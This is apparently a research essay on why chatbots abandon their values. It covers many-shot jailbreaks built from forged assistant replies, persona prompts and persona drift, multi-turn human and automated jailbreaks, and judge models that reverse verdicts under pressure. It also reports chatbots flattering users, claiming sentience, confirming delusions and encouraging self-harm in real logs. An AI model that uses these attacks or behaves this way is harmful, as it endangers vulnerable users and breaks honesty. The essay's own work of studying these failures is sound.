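Each figure comes from 100 replies, so a starting rate of 1% reflects a single reply and the predictions could be far off. Even so, the effect of a demonstration does not match that of any fixed number of extra attempts. Four demonstrations brought the rate for insults to 42%, whereas the formula predicts 10% for four extra attempts. On the first set of harmful requests, four demonstrations had no effect, and 48 had less effect than the formula predicts.

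A more basic reason not to count demonstrations as attempts is that the model never has a chance to refuse the requests in them, because the attacker writes both the requests and the compliant replies. Resets help an attacker by erasing refusals, but demonstrations contain no refusals. A model that remembered every previous conversation would have no failed attempts here to make it wary. The reset explanation therefore doesn't cover many-shot prompting, even in the broader form that includes search on other models.

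A defender can object that a person would normally know such a record was false. To put a person in the same position, an attacker would need to convince her that she had already helped with 200 crimes that day, and people rarely face false records of their own conduct outside psychology experiments. Models may fail under many-shot prompting because they can't tell a false record of their own conduct from a real one, so the results don't prove that models have worse values than people.

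### Weak values or a forged past

If the model's values are weak, enough bad examples should change its behavior regardless of who seems to have written them. If its values are firm but it mistakes forged replies for its own earlier ones, relabelling those replies as someone else's should remove most of the effect.

Grok's results fit the forgery explanation. Liu and colleagues put the reckless advice either in the assistant's earlier turns or in a tool's output, then asked the model to continue in the same style. When the advice appeared in its own earlier turns, Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time for finance and 19.0% for sports, but less than 2% when the advice came from a tool.

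Gemini is an exception, because fabricated assistant turns alone produced misaligned answers less than 5% of the time. Asking it to continue in the same style raised the rate by about 45 percentage points, whether the bad advice appeared as its own or as a tool's. Gemini was following an instruction to imitate bad behaviour, and the effect didn't depend on it treating the advice as its own. The same instruction with sensible advice in the prompt produced no misaligned answers.

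Claude 2.0 doesn't fit either. Anil and colleagues replaced the user and assistant labels with "Question" and "Answer", translated them into another language, or swapped them so that the insults appeared under the user's label. The attack still worked, if anything better than before. But when Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the real markers with imitations, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B went back to refusing nearly all the harmful requests, though it still often insulted the user. They suspect this was partly because such a small model couldn't make sense of the unfamiliar markers.

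They also tried to help the model tell its own words from a user's. They added an internal signal they had earlier linked to a model recognising its own writing, but it either had no effect or disrupted normal use as well. They then trained the model to pick out words carrying an artificial "assistant" signal. It learned to do this perfectly, but became no better at refusing many-shot attacks. Another experiment gives the forgery explanation more support. Training the model to predict the fake assistant's replies, as well as to give its own proper reply, greatly flattened the trend, perhaps because it sharpened the difference between the two speakers. They abandoned this method because it might also have taught the model the bad behaviour.

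Even a perfectly convincing forged record would explain only part of the failure. Suppose a woman with amnesia reads forged records that convince her she has spent years defrauding pensioners. She might be horrified and stop. The records give her a false belief about what she did, but they don't make fraud any more acceptable. To carry on, she would also have to care more about acting in character than about the pensioners. A model that continues a forged record of harmful replies fails in the same two ways. It wrongly treats the replies as its own past behavior, and it lets that behavior determine what it does next.

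A good test would compare forged replies with harmful replies that the model gave earlier in the conversation. If both had the same effect, the model's tendency to continue whatever came before would matter much more than its inability to spot forgeries.

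## Persona drift in long experimental conversations

In an ordinary long conversation, unlike a many-shot prompt, the model wrote the earlier replies itself, and they stay in its context. Some of these conversations still produce persona drift. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

### A direction for the default character

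To measure drift, Lu and colleagues first needed to know how a model's internal activity changes when it changes character. They listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and hive, and wrote five prompts for each, telling the model to play that role. In every role, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another model checked which answers were in character. For each role, the researchers then averaged the first model's internal activity over those answers.

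The averages differed most along one direction, which was much the same in all three models. Ghosts and bards were towards one end, reviewers and consultants towards the other, and the model's default character was very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

v = average activity as the default assistant − average activity across the roles

A model's position at any moment is its current activity projected onto v, so a high value means the model is close to its default character.

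Changing the activity along this axis also changes behaviour. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When its activity was pushed away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Two models that had not yet had assistant training described themselves more often as therapists or consultants when their activity was pushed towards the assistant end. The default character therefore seems to draw on helpful people in the original training text.

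### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each domain they invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran the whole set with each of three models as the user, and people read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural.

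The models stayed near their default character in conversations about coding or writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in those about AI selfhood, whichever model played the user. Retries can't explain the drift, because the simulated users weren't attempting jailbreaks and the results are averages over all the conversations, not the worst of many. However, real users might behave differently, and none of the three models was a leading commercial system or used reasoning.

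A model can leave its default character without doing anything wrong, so Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether distance from the default leads to harm. The first turn combined one of the 275 roles with one of ten harmless questions, and the second was one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role also mattered, since angel and demon were about equally far from the default but the demon gave more harmful answers.

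A prompt assigned the role in this test, so the result doesn't establish that gradual drift has the same effect. The evidence that it does comes from a few case studies. In one, a user was growing convinced of a theory of AI sentience, and Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These cases resemble incidents with real users, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often drift ends this way.

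### Persona prompts and a limit on drift

Prompts that assign a model a bad character are very effective on the first attempt. Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and harmful questions from an existing jailbreak dataset. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona and 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. If all the questions were equally hard, an attacker would need somewhere between 23 and 430 attempts per question without a persona to match the persona prompts' success rate, depending on the model.

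The prompts may succeed partly because whoever built the dataset searched for ones that worked and didn't report the search. Some of the harmful answers are also opinions voiced in character, such as those of a fictional author who wants to limit women to advisory roles in politics. A human actor might say the same lines without sharing the opinion.

To test whether keeping a model near its default prevents harm, Lu and colleagues limited how far its activity could move along the axis. With h for the activity, v scaled to length one and τ for the lowest position allowed, the rule is

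h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the position is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it back to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. Applying the rule to a band of layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. The researchers picked the best of many settings partly by its results on these prompts, so the figure may slightly overstate the effect.

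Leaving the default character therefore causes some harmful answers. But about 40% of the harmful answers remained, so the axis doesn't capture everything that a persona prompt does. Lu and colleagues didn't measure a comparable reduction for gradual drift, but when they replayed the case studies with the limit in place, the models gave safer replies, such as encouraging the isolated users to seek out other people.

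### Cumulative drift or a fresh response

Drift could build up over a conversation, or the model could be responding afresh to messages that happen to become more provocative. A simple equation covers both possibilities. Let x be the model's distance from its default at turn t, and let f(m) be the push from the latest user message:

x(t) = a · x(t − 1) + f(m(t))

If a is 0, each reply depends only on the latest message. If a is 1, every push adds to the ones before, and the drift has no limit. For values in between, repeated similar messages move the model towards a fixed distance of f / (1 − a).

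Lu and colleagues predicted each model's position in its next reply from the meaning of the user's message, using about 15,000 messages per model. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This is hard to reconcile with simple accumulation, because if a were 1, the change at each turn would equal the push from the latest message, so the message should predict the change well.

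The low figure for change might seem to count against a fresh response too, but it doesn't. If a is 0, the change is the latest push minus the one before, and the latest message reveals only part of that difference. Suppose that messages explain a share R of the variation in position, that the pushes of successive messages have a correlation of ρ, and that the rest is independent noise. The share of the change that the latest message explains is then

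(1 − ρ)² · R / (2 · (1 − ρR))

This gives 10% when ρ is between about 0.47 and 0.64, a plausible range for successive messages in one conversation. Both measured figures are therefore consistent with a model that responds afresh each time.

One case study is consistent with this. Qwen was prompted to act as an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen gradually returned to its default range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

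The regression has two weaknesses, however. It combined all four domains, so part of its success may come from distinguishing coding conversations from therapy ones. The simulated user also wrote each message in response to what the model had just said, so the latest message partly reflects the earlier conversation. Separating the effect of the last message from that of the earlier conversation requires an experiment that keeps the last message the same and changes what came before it.

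### The same message after different histories

In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their simulated users disclosed things at four levels, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. Pairs of conversations reached the same level by different routes. For example, one built up to vulnerability while the other stayed there throughout. The researchers then added the same message to both conversations and compared the replies on 26 measures of how the model relates to the user, such as empathy and whether it accepts the user's view of a situation.

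The history made a detectable difference in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%). The most sensitive measure was whether the model accepted the user's framing, which differed in 18 of 32 comparisons. Changing only the order of the disclosures, or only the deepest one, had an effect in about 2% of comparisons or fewer. When Kwok and colleagues increased both the depth of disclosure and the number of turns spent at the deeper levels, 20.4% of comparisons differed. This suggests that exposure has a cumulative effect, though they couldn't separate the effects of depth, duration and recency.

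The effects also outlasted the disclosures. After a conversation had become deeply personal, 38 combinations of model and measure differed from those in a conversation that had stayed shallow. Four shallow turns later, 30 of the 38 still differed, and the median effect had fallen to 58% of its original size. At that rate, it would halve about every five turns. For these behaviours, at least, *a* seems to be well above 0 but below 1.

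Most of this drift is not a failure of values. In one conversation, the user mentioned panic attacks and then spent four turns on schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user needed to find a project rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol still advised them to stop if searching triggered another attack. Some users would find that considerate and others intrusive, but the advice reflects the earlier mention of panic attacks rather than corrupted values.

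Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human volunteers in emotional-support chats. As users opened up, willingness to accept their framing changed differently in three of the models than in the volunteers. As users drew back, it changed differently in all eight. So people and models may differ more in how they return to normal than in how they respond to growing intimacy. The comparison is rough because the human and model conversations covered different material.

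Refusals also carry over from one turn to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models series of similar questions and recorded whether each reply repeated the behaviour of the previous one. On two sets of risky requests, a model was 57 to 59 percentage points more likely to refuse just after refusing than just after answering. Requests that deserve refusal tend to come next to each other, which may explain part of this difference. When Simhi and colleagues compared replies to the same question after different earlier replies, using only Llama 3.1 8B, the difference shrank to about 17 points on one set and 5 on the other.

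This carryover is still an effect of the earlier conversation. The model wrote nearly all the earlier replies itself, so the effect doesn't depend on fabricated replies the way many-shot prompting does. The most recent reply had the largest influence, and replies from two and three turns back had smaller effects. The carryover largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing.

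*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) found even less effect of conversation history. The study put models in the role of therapy clients and asked about their pasts and fears. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all told stories of harsh training and fear of replacement, while Claude kept declining the role. Removing the conversation history changed how often these themes appeared by only 0.13 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41).

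The therapist's manner mattered much more. The models' answers to a standard anxiety questionnaire fell in the moderate or severe range in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with a cognitive-therapy style, and none with a neutral therapist or one who set firm boundaries. The scores show that a model takes on a different character in response to the current framing and that memory contributed little, but they aren't evidence that the model feels anxious.

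Even when drift accumulates, it may soon level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' divergence from the intended behaviour stabilised on rewriting tasks and in simulated customer conversations, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Drift also levels off in the equation for any a below 1.

The evidence suggests that persona drift is mainly a response to the latest message, with a smaller contribution from earlier ones. If so, a message from late in a therapy conversation should cause most of the same drift even when it is the first thing the model reads. The earlier turns would matter largely because they lead a user to write that message. Memory would then give the model little protection, since each provocative message would have much of its effect regardless of what came before.

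### Repetition and pressure

Models can also change their answers by chance, so a reversal late in a conversation isn't necessarily a response to anything the user wrote. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) separated the effects of chance and pressure on models acting as judges. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose the better answer in 100 pairs. The researchers then repeated the prompt exactly, asked neutrally for a second look, or challenged the verdict by expressing doubt, appealing to experts or giving an argument.

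| What followed the first verdict | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The same prompt again | 1.0% |
| A neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| A challenge in favour of the rejected answer | 49% |
| The same, with an appeal to experts | 74% |
| A challenge in favour of an answer chosen regardless of the verdict | 19.4% |
| The same, with an appeal to experts | 31.7% |

Repeating the prompt produced far fewer reversals than a challenge did, so sampling noise is not the main cause. The neutral request also produced far fewer, so being asked twice is not the main cause either. Almost all of the 49% must therefore come from the content of the challenge. The judges ran at temperature 0, so the 1.0% is a poor guide to how much verdicts vary in ordinary use. The comparison between conditions is still sound, because all of them used the same setting.

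The lower figure of 19.4% comes from a counterbalanced test, in which about half the challenges supported the judge's own verdict. The judges chose the answer that the challenger named 49.4% of the time after a challenge and 51.3% of the time after a neutral request, which suggests that they were not simply obeying the challenger. These figures imply that the judges abandoned about a fifth of their verdicts whether the challenger opposed or supported them.

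This yielding looks more like a loss of confidence than persuasion, which makes the 49% harder to interpret. In the counterbalanced test, challenges against the verdict seem to have overturned it less than half as often as in the first test, so the first test's higher rate may depend on some detail of the set-up.

Dutta and Moharir also sent several challenges in a row. The share of verdicts that differed from the original was 10.2% after an expression of doubt, rose to 39.0% after an appeal to experts, and fell to 18.6% after an argument from evidence. The judges' verdicts depended heavily on the latest kind of challenge, much as position on the Assistant Axis depends on the latest message. If pressure had simply accumulated, reversals would have been most common after the last challenge.

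Changing a verdict about two chatbot answers is very different from giving up a value, and is sometimes right. The reversal rate was 75% for pairs the two judges had initially disagreed on and 43% for the rest. But the judges also reversed 45% of the verdicts that had matched human preferences, so they weren't just correcting mistakes.

### Attractor states

Two models talking to each other can drift without human pressure. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns with either a copy of themselves or a different model. They used a separate program to map each reply to a point, with replies similar in content and style close together, after removing the effect of the topic.

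When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started near those of other models but moved towards a region of their own. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like because the conversations kept ending up there. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's end region was larger than the typical spread within its own. The pattern remained when the researchers stopped assigning sides in the debate, and when they repeated selected conversations, these ended in similar places.

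When different models debated each other, their end points were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to.

Ko and Geiping cite an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. At least 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to a kind of symbolic near-silence. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies.

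Such feedback could make drift build up even if neither model gave any weight to its own past. Each would respond only to the latest message, but that message would be a little more extreme because of the reply before it. The same could happen with a human user who grows more intense as the model agrees. A conversation can therefore drift far even if a, measured with fixed messages, is close to 0.

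An attractor can also be harmless, or even helpful. Lu and colleagues describe the default assistant as an attractor, since ordinary questions drew Qwen back to it. The end regions that Ko and Geiping found differ mostly in style. Gemini and Qwen tended to soften the positions they had been told to defend, while Grok remained strongly supportive.

### Retries within one chat

Multi-turn attacks make attempts harder to count, because an attacker can fail and try again within what looks like one conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. Experienced human red-teamers attacked four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences for which the reported success rates of automated attacks were in single digits. On three of the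 defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

Up to three red-teamers worked on each request. Each had 30 minutes, started from scratch and could choose among three temperatures. A second person took over only if the first had partly succeeded, and a third only if a reviewer rejected an earlier success. If all three had always tried independently, an overall success rate of 70% would imply a rate of at least 33% for each. The true rate for one person must therefore be between about 33% and 70%. That is high, but it isn't the success rate for a first message or a first conversation.

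More than nine in ten successful conversations on these requests took more than one turn. The full published collection, which also covers a separate test on biology, contains 2,912 prompts in 537 successful conversations, an average of about 5.4 each. Successes took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, which is long enough to include abandoned chats. Li and colleagues published only the successful conversations, so abandoned chats can't be counted from the collection.

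The same problem is easier to see in automated attacks. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) breaks five multi-turn attacks into parts. After each reply, one part determines whether the attack continues, rephrases the last message, goes back to an earlier turn or stops. Going back removes the later turns from the model's context, so it is a partial reset within a single reported attack. When the researchers gave all five attacks the same number of turns, retries and restarts, some lost much of their advantage. Repeated random tries at one fixed strategy could also do about as well as deliberately inventing new strategies, as the reset explanation predicts.

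Retries don't explain all of the fragility, however. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single messages with multi-turn conversations at one attempt each and reports that the conversations exposed more failures. The conversations were prewritten and may reflect some hidden search, but the target model saw each one only once.

Rephrasing a refused request in the same chat also differs from sending it in a new one, because the refusal stays in the model's context. The carryover that Simhi and colleagues measured suggests that this makes the next refusal somewhat more likely. An attacker can avoid this effect by starting a new chat, though for a fixed question they found it to be only 5 to 17 percentage points.

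## Failures reported from ordinary use

Red-teamers and simulated users talk to a model to see what it will do, but most people who open a chatbot want an answer or some company and have no reason to reset the conversation and try again. If a model departs from its usual values with these people, an attacker's resets can't be the cause.

### Bing in February 2023

In early February 2023, Microsoft let a limited group of people try a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology and also went by Sydney. Users soon posted conversations in which it turned combative. In one that Ben Thompson mentions in his newsletter, Stratechery, it insisted that the year was 2022 and that the second Avatar film hadn't come out yet.

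Microsoft's account of the first week of testing, quoted in *Microsoft Reports on The Past 7-Days Testing the New Bing* (2023), said that users could provoke Bing into replies outside its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. One reason it gave was that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) then announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the context and start a new topic. Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 or more messages. In a follow-up post, also called *The new Bing and Edge* (2023), Microsoft wrote that "a handful of cases" had led to the cap, and that internal testing would not typically have turned up such long sessions. Microsoft later raised the session limit to six turns and planned to raise it further.

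The remedy was a forced reset. Microsoft thought Bing behaved worse because it had too much earlier conversation to deal with, whereas the reset explanation attributes such behavior to having too little.

The best-known Bing conversations weren't quite ordinary use. Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) reports that Bing alarmed two technology writers, Thompson and Kevin Roose of the New York Times. Roose talked to Sydney for two hours and had trouble sleeping afterwards, but he admits in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) that he had pushed it out of its comfort zone. Thompson tried prompts that other people had reported, but they never seemed to work for him, and he wondered whether Microsoft was updating Bing in the meantime. The replies may also have depended on chance or on what came earlier in the conversation. By then people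 were deliberately trying to bring out Sydney, so some of the later reports must come from retries.

### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

In August 2025, the New York Times reported that Matt and Maria Raine were suing OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI then published a post about how ChatGPT handles such crises, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025).

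OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) refers to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI concedes that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the problem is probably real, but the post doesn't quantify it.

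Long conversations would be more likely to include a failure even if the model's safeguards never weakened, because they contain more replies. Suppose that every reply to a distressed user has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful. A conversation with 10 replies then has a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 300 has a 26% chance. The same formula applies to repeated attempts, though here one user makes them all in a single chat without resetting it. Finding out whether the safeguards also weaken requires measuring the failure rate per reply at different points in a conversation.

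### Logs from people who were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on individual cases. It uses chat logs, supplied by users or their families, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed in this way, and journalists referred a few more. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, and its labels matched the majority view of human checkers 78% of the time.

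The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of these and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. (The paper gives both 17% and 33.3% for how often it encouraged violence.)

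Encouraging self-harm is clearly a failure of values that these models normally show. Flattery is harder to classify because it may be their default behavior, which would make it a bad default rather than a sign of fragile values. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) attributes flattery to training on human feedback, since users often reward replies that agree with them.

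Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may be more likely to bring up love and sentience, so these results don't show that the model got worse as conversations went on.

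Nobody in this group was looking for a weakness, but they started about 250 conversations each on average. If each new conversation had an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, 92% of people who started 250 would have at least one that did. One participant did something close to an attacker's search, asking for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the safeguards, pasting it into many conversations and repeatedly revising it. This user wanted to undo the effect of resets, though, rather than exploit it.

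### The same histories with newer models

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed parts of these logs to other models. They chose 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, mostly about 20 messages long, because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them. In each test, a model received the original transcript up to one of the user's messages and wrote one reply, which an AI judge scored. The model's own replies were never carried into later tests. Each reply is therefore a first attempt, though the model had to continue from another chatbot's words.

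| Source of the replies | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.8% |

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, so its drop from 86.2% to 50.3% is a rough measure of how much the selection of cases exaggerates the rate of bad replies. The researchers expected a drop because they had picked harmful conversations. If a reply was bad partly by chance, a second sample from the same model will often be better. They also suggest that the original chatbot had context the replay lacked, such as a system prompt or memory of other conversations, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

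Even so, half of GPT-4o's new replies had delusional content, far too many to be rare bad luck. Once a conversation had reached this state, a user needed only one or two more replies to get another delusional one.

Length also made individual replies worse. When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before a stretch of conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way, they estimated that 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, lowered the rate of replies discouraging harm by about 4, and had no clear effect on flattery. These are rates per reply, so the larger number of replies in a long conversation can't explain the changes. The results support OpenAI's claim that safeguards weaken with length. Most of the self-harm failures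 occurred without the extra 350 messages, though, which fits the evidence from simulated conversations that recent messages matter more than distant ones.

### What developers have changed

The week after its August statement, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and add parental controls. In October, the company updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that replies falling short of OpenAI's standards became 65% to 80% less common. It also reports that the newest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them.

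The new model did better on some of these measurements. The share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about mental health rose from 27% for the earlier GPT-5 to 92%. But according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built this test around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Almost any different model would do better on a list of the old one's mistakes, just as GPT-4o did better when the researchers ran it again. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide.

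The replays are a check from outside OpenAI, though OpenAI helped to fund them. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts, and facilitated it in under 1%. Its low rate of delusional content is a large improvement on GPT-4o but a smaller one on GPT-4 Turbo, so OpenAI was partly fixing a problem that had worsened with GPT-4o. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason at length made no clear difference, which gives little support to the idea that reasoning explains the improvement. A low rate of delusional content doesn't make a model safe, since Qwen3.5 9B had the lowest rate in the table but discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time.

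OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can carry into a new conversation. In tests spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. This is some evidence that forgetting had been making the model less safe, as the reset explanation would predict. But OpenAI also trained the model to use such context more carefully, and safe responses within single long conversations improved too, by 50% and 16% respectively. The model hadn't forgotten anything in those conversations, so the gain can't all come from memory.

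### Cases from a very large population

The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling. That number can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many conversations it was drawn from or how many similar cases went unreported.

If a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000, it will fail about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. If only 1% of those failures reach a journalist or a support group, the public will still hear of about ten. Even if the model failed only once in 10 million conversations, at least one failure in 100 million conversations would be practically certain. A reported case therefore proves that failure is possible, but provides very little information about how likely it was.

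This makes the reset explanation somewhat more plausible again, because 100 million people trying once each produce as many failures as one attacker trying 100 million times. But the number of users explains only why failures are found. A person may have encountered one in an ordinary first conversation, where remembering that person's earlier attempts would not have prevented it.

The rate of one in 100,000 is also compatible with quite weak values, because most conversations are about things like code or recipes and never test how a model treats a delusional or suicidal user. If one conversation in 1,000 does test this, the 1,000 failures come from 100,000 conversations, and the model fails in 1% of them. If only one in 20,000 does, the model fails in 20% of the conversations that test it.

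Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closest to measuring a real rate. They ran AI classifiers on 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers flagged 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, for severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which includes confirming delusions and making up information. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of the sample.

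In most of the groups of similar conversations examined, the distortion got worse as the conversation went on. Users typically asked for validation, got it and built on it. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. People who are pleased with a conversation probably continue it, so long conversations may contain more distortion partly because users who were contradicted left early.

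### What a log study would need

The Claude study used a random sample, but it reports failures as a share of all conversations, including the many that gave the model no occasion to fail. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is a measure of users at risk and not of the model's failures. Dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless, because they come from different products and the first is a share of conversations while the second is a share of users.

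To estimate a first-attempt rate, researchers would have to pick out the occasions from the users' messages alone, without looking at the replies. An occasion might be a user's first statement of a delusional belief. The rate is then

first-attempt rate = failures on a user's first occasion / users with at least one occasion

Testing whether failures depend on repeated attempts requires linking each user's conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations in isolation, so they couldn't tell a person's first from their 250th. Grouping failures by how many conversations the user had already had would show whether the failure rate rises. Replaying the same message after shorter and longer histories would help separate the effect of history length from the effect of which users continue.

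The grader would also have to be extremely accurate, because failures are so rare. The 0.076% is about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations, and a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750 false flags. Sharma and colleagues report that their main classifier came within one severity level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still make many mistakes about which conversations are severe.

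A sample of 1.5 million users would be large enough for a useful estimate. If one user in 1,000 gave the model an occasion to fail, and it failed on 1% of those first occasions, the sample would contain about 15 failures, which would put the rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.6%. Only the companies have logs on that scale. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with outside researchers, but those researchers would also need the conversations in which a distressed user got a good answer to calculate a rate.

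## Explanations of first-attempt failure that do not need resets

Even a perfect log study would show only how often models fail on a first attempt, not why. The reset explanation doesn't show why either, since the chance of success on each attempt is one of its assumptions. Several other explanations might account for that chance, but they differ on whether a failure is evidence of weak values.

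### Conflicting norms

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) argues that training gives a model dispositions to be helpful, honest and harmless, but no ability to weigh these norms when they conflict, so the wording of the prompt determines which disposition it acts on. In one example, a student who can't find anyone to practise with for a school debate asks the model to argue for a hateful position without hedging. Helping the student would conflict with refusing to write hate speech even if the story were true, so the attack doesn't depend on deceiving the model.

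People often face such conflicts. Millière borrows an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which someone can keep a promise or prevent a serious accident, but not both. Both duties matter, but a little thought shows that preventing the accident matters more. Psychologists often distinguish quick, intuitive judgements from slower reasoning that can overrule them. According to Millière, ordinary language models have only something like the intuitive judgements.

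Millière concedes that people fall for similar tricks. For example, a caller might claim to be a colleague locked out of vital files an hour before a deadline, so that an employee's duty to help conflicts with the duty to protect information. Such tricks work better on people who are stressed, overloaded or in a hurry. He argues that people who fall for them have failed to deliberate, and that the capacity to deliberate still explains why people are much more resilient than models.

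The reply is hard to test because, if everyone who gives in counts as not having deliberated, no result could count against it. Measuring deliberation separately, for example by varying how long people have to answer, would fix this. Millière also gives no measured comparison of people and models, and he grants that a successful attack becomes almost inevitable with enough attempts, even when each has a negligible chance. Some of the difference he wants to explain could therefore come from attackers making more attempts on models than on people.

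### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may lack this capacity too. Millière tried his prompts on DeepSeek R1 and found that it sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied. He also asked it for a hateful speech about philosophers, telling it to consider first whether the speech would break its guidelines. Its reasoning ended in a refusal but included the speech, written out sentence by sentence as part of the assessment. These are selected examples from one model, so they don't provide a failure rate.

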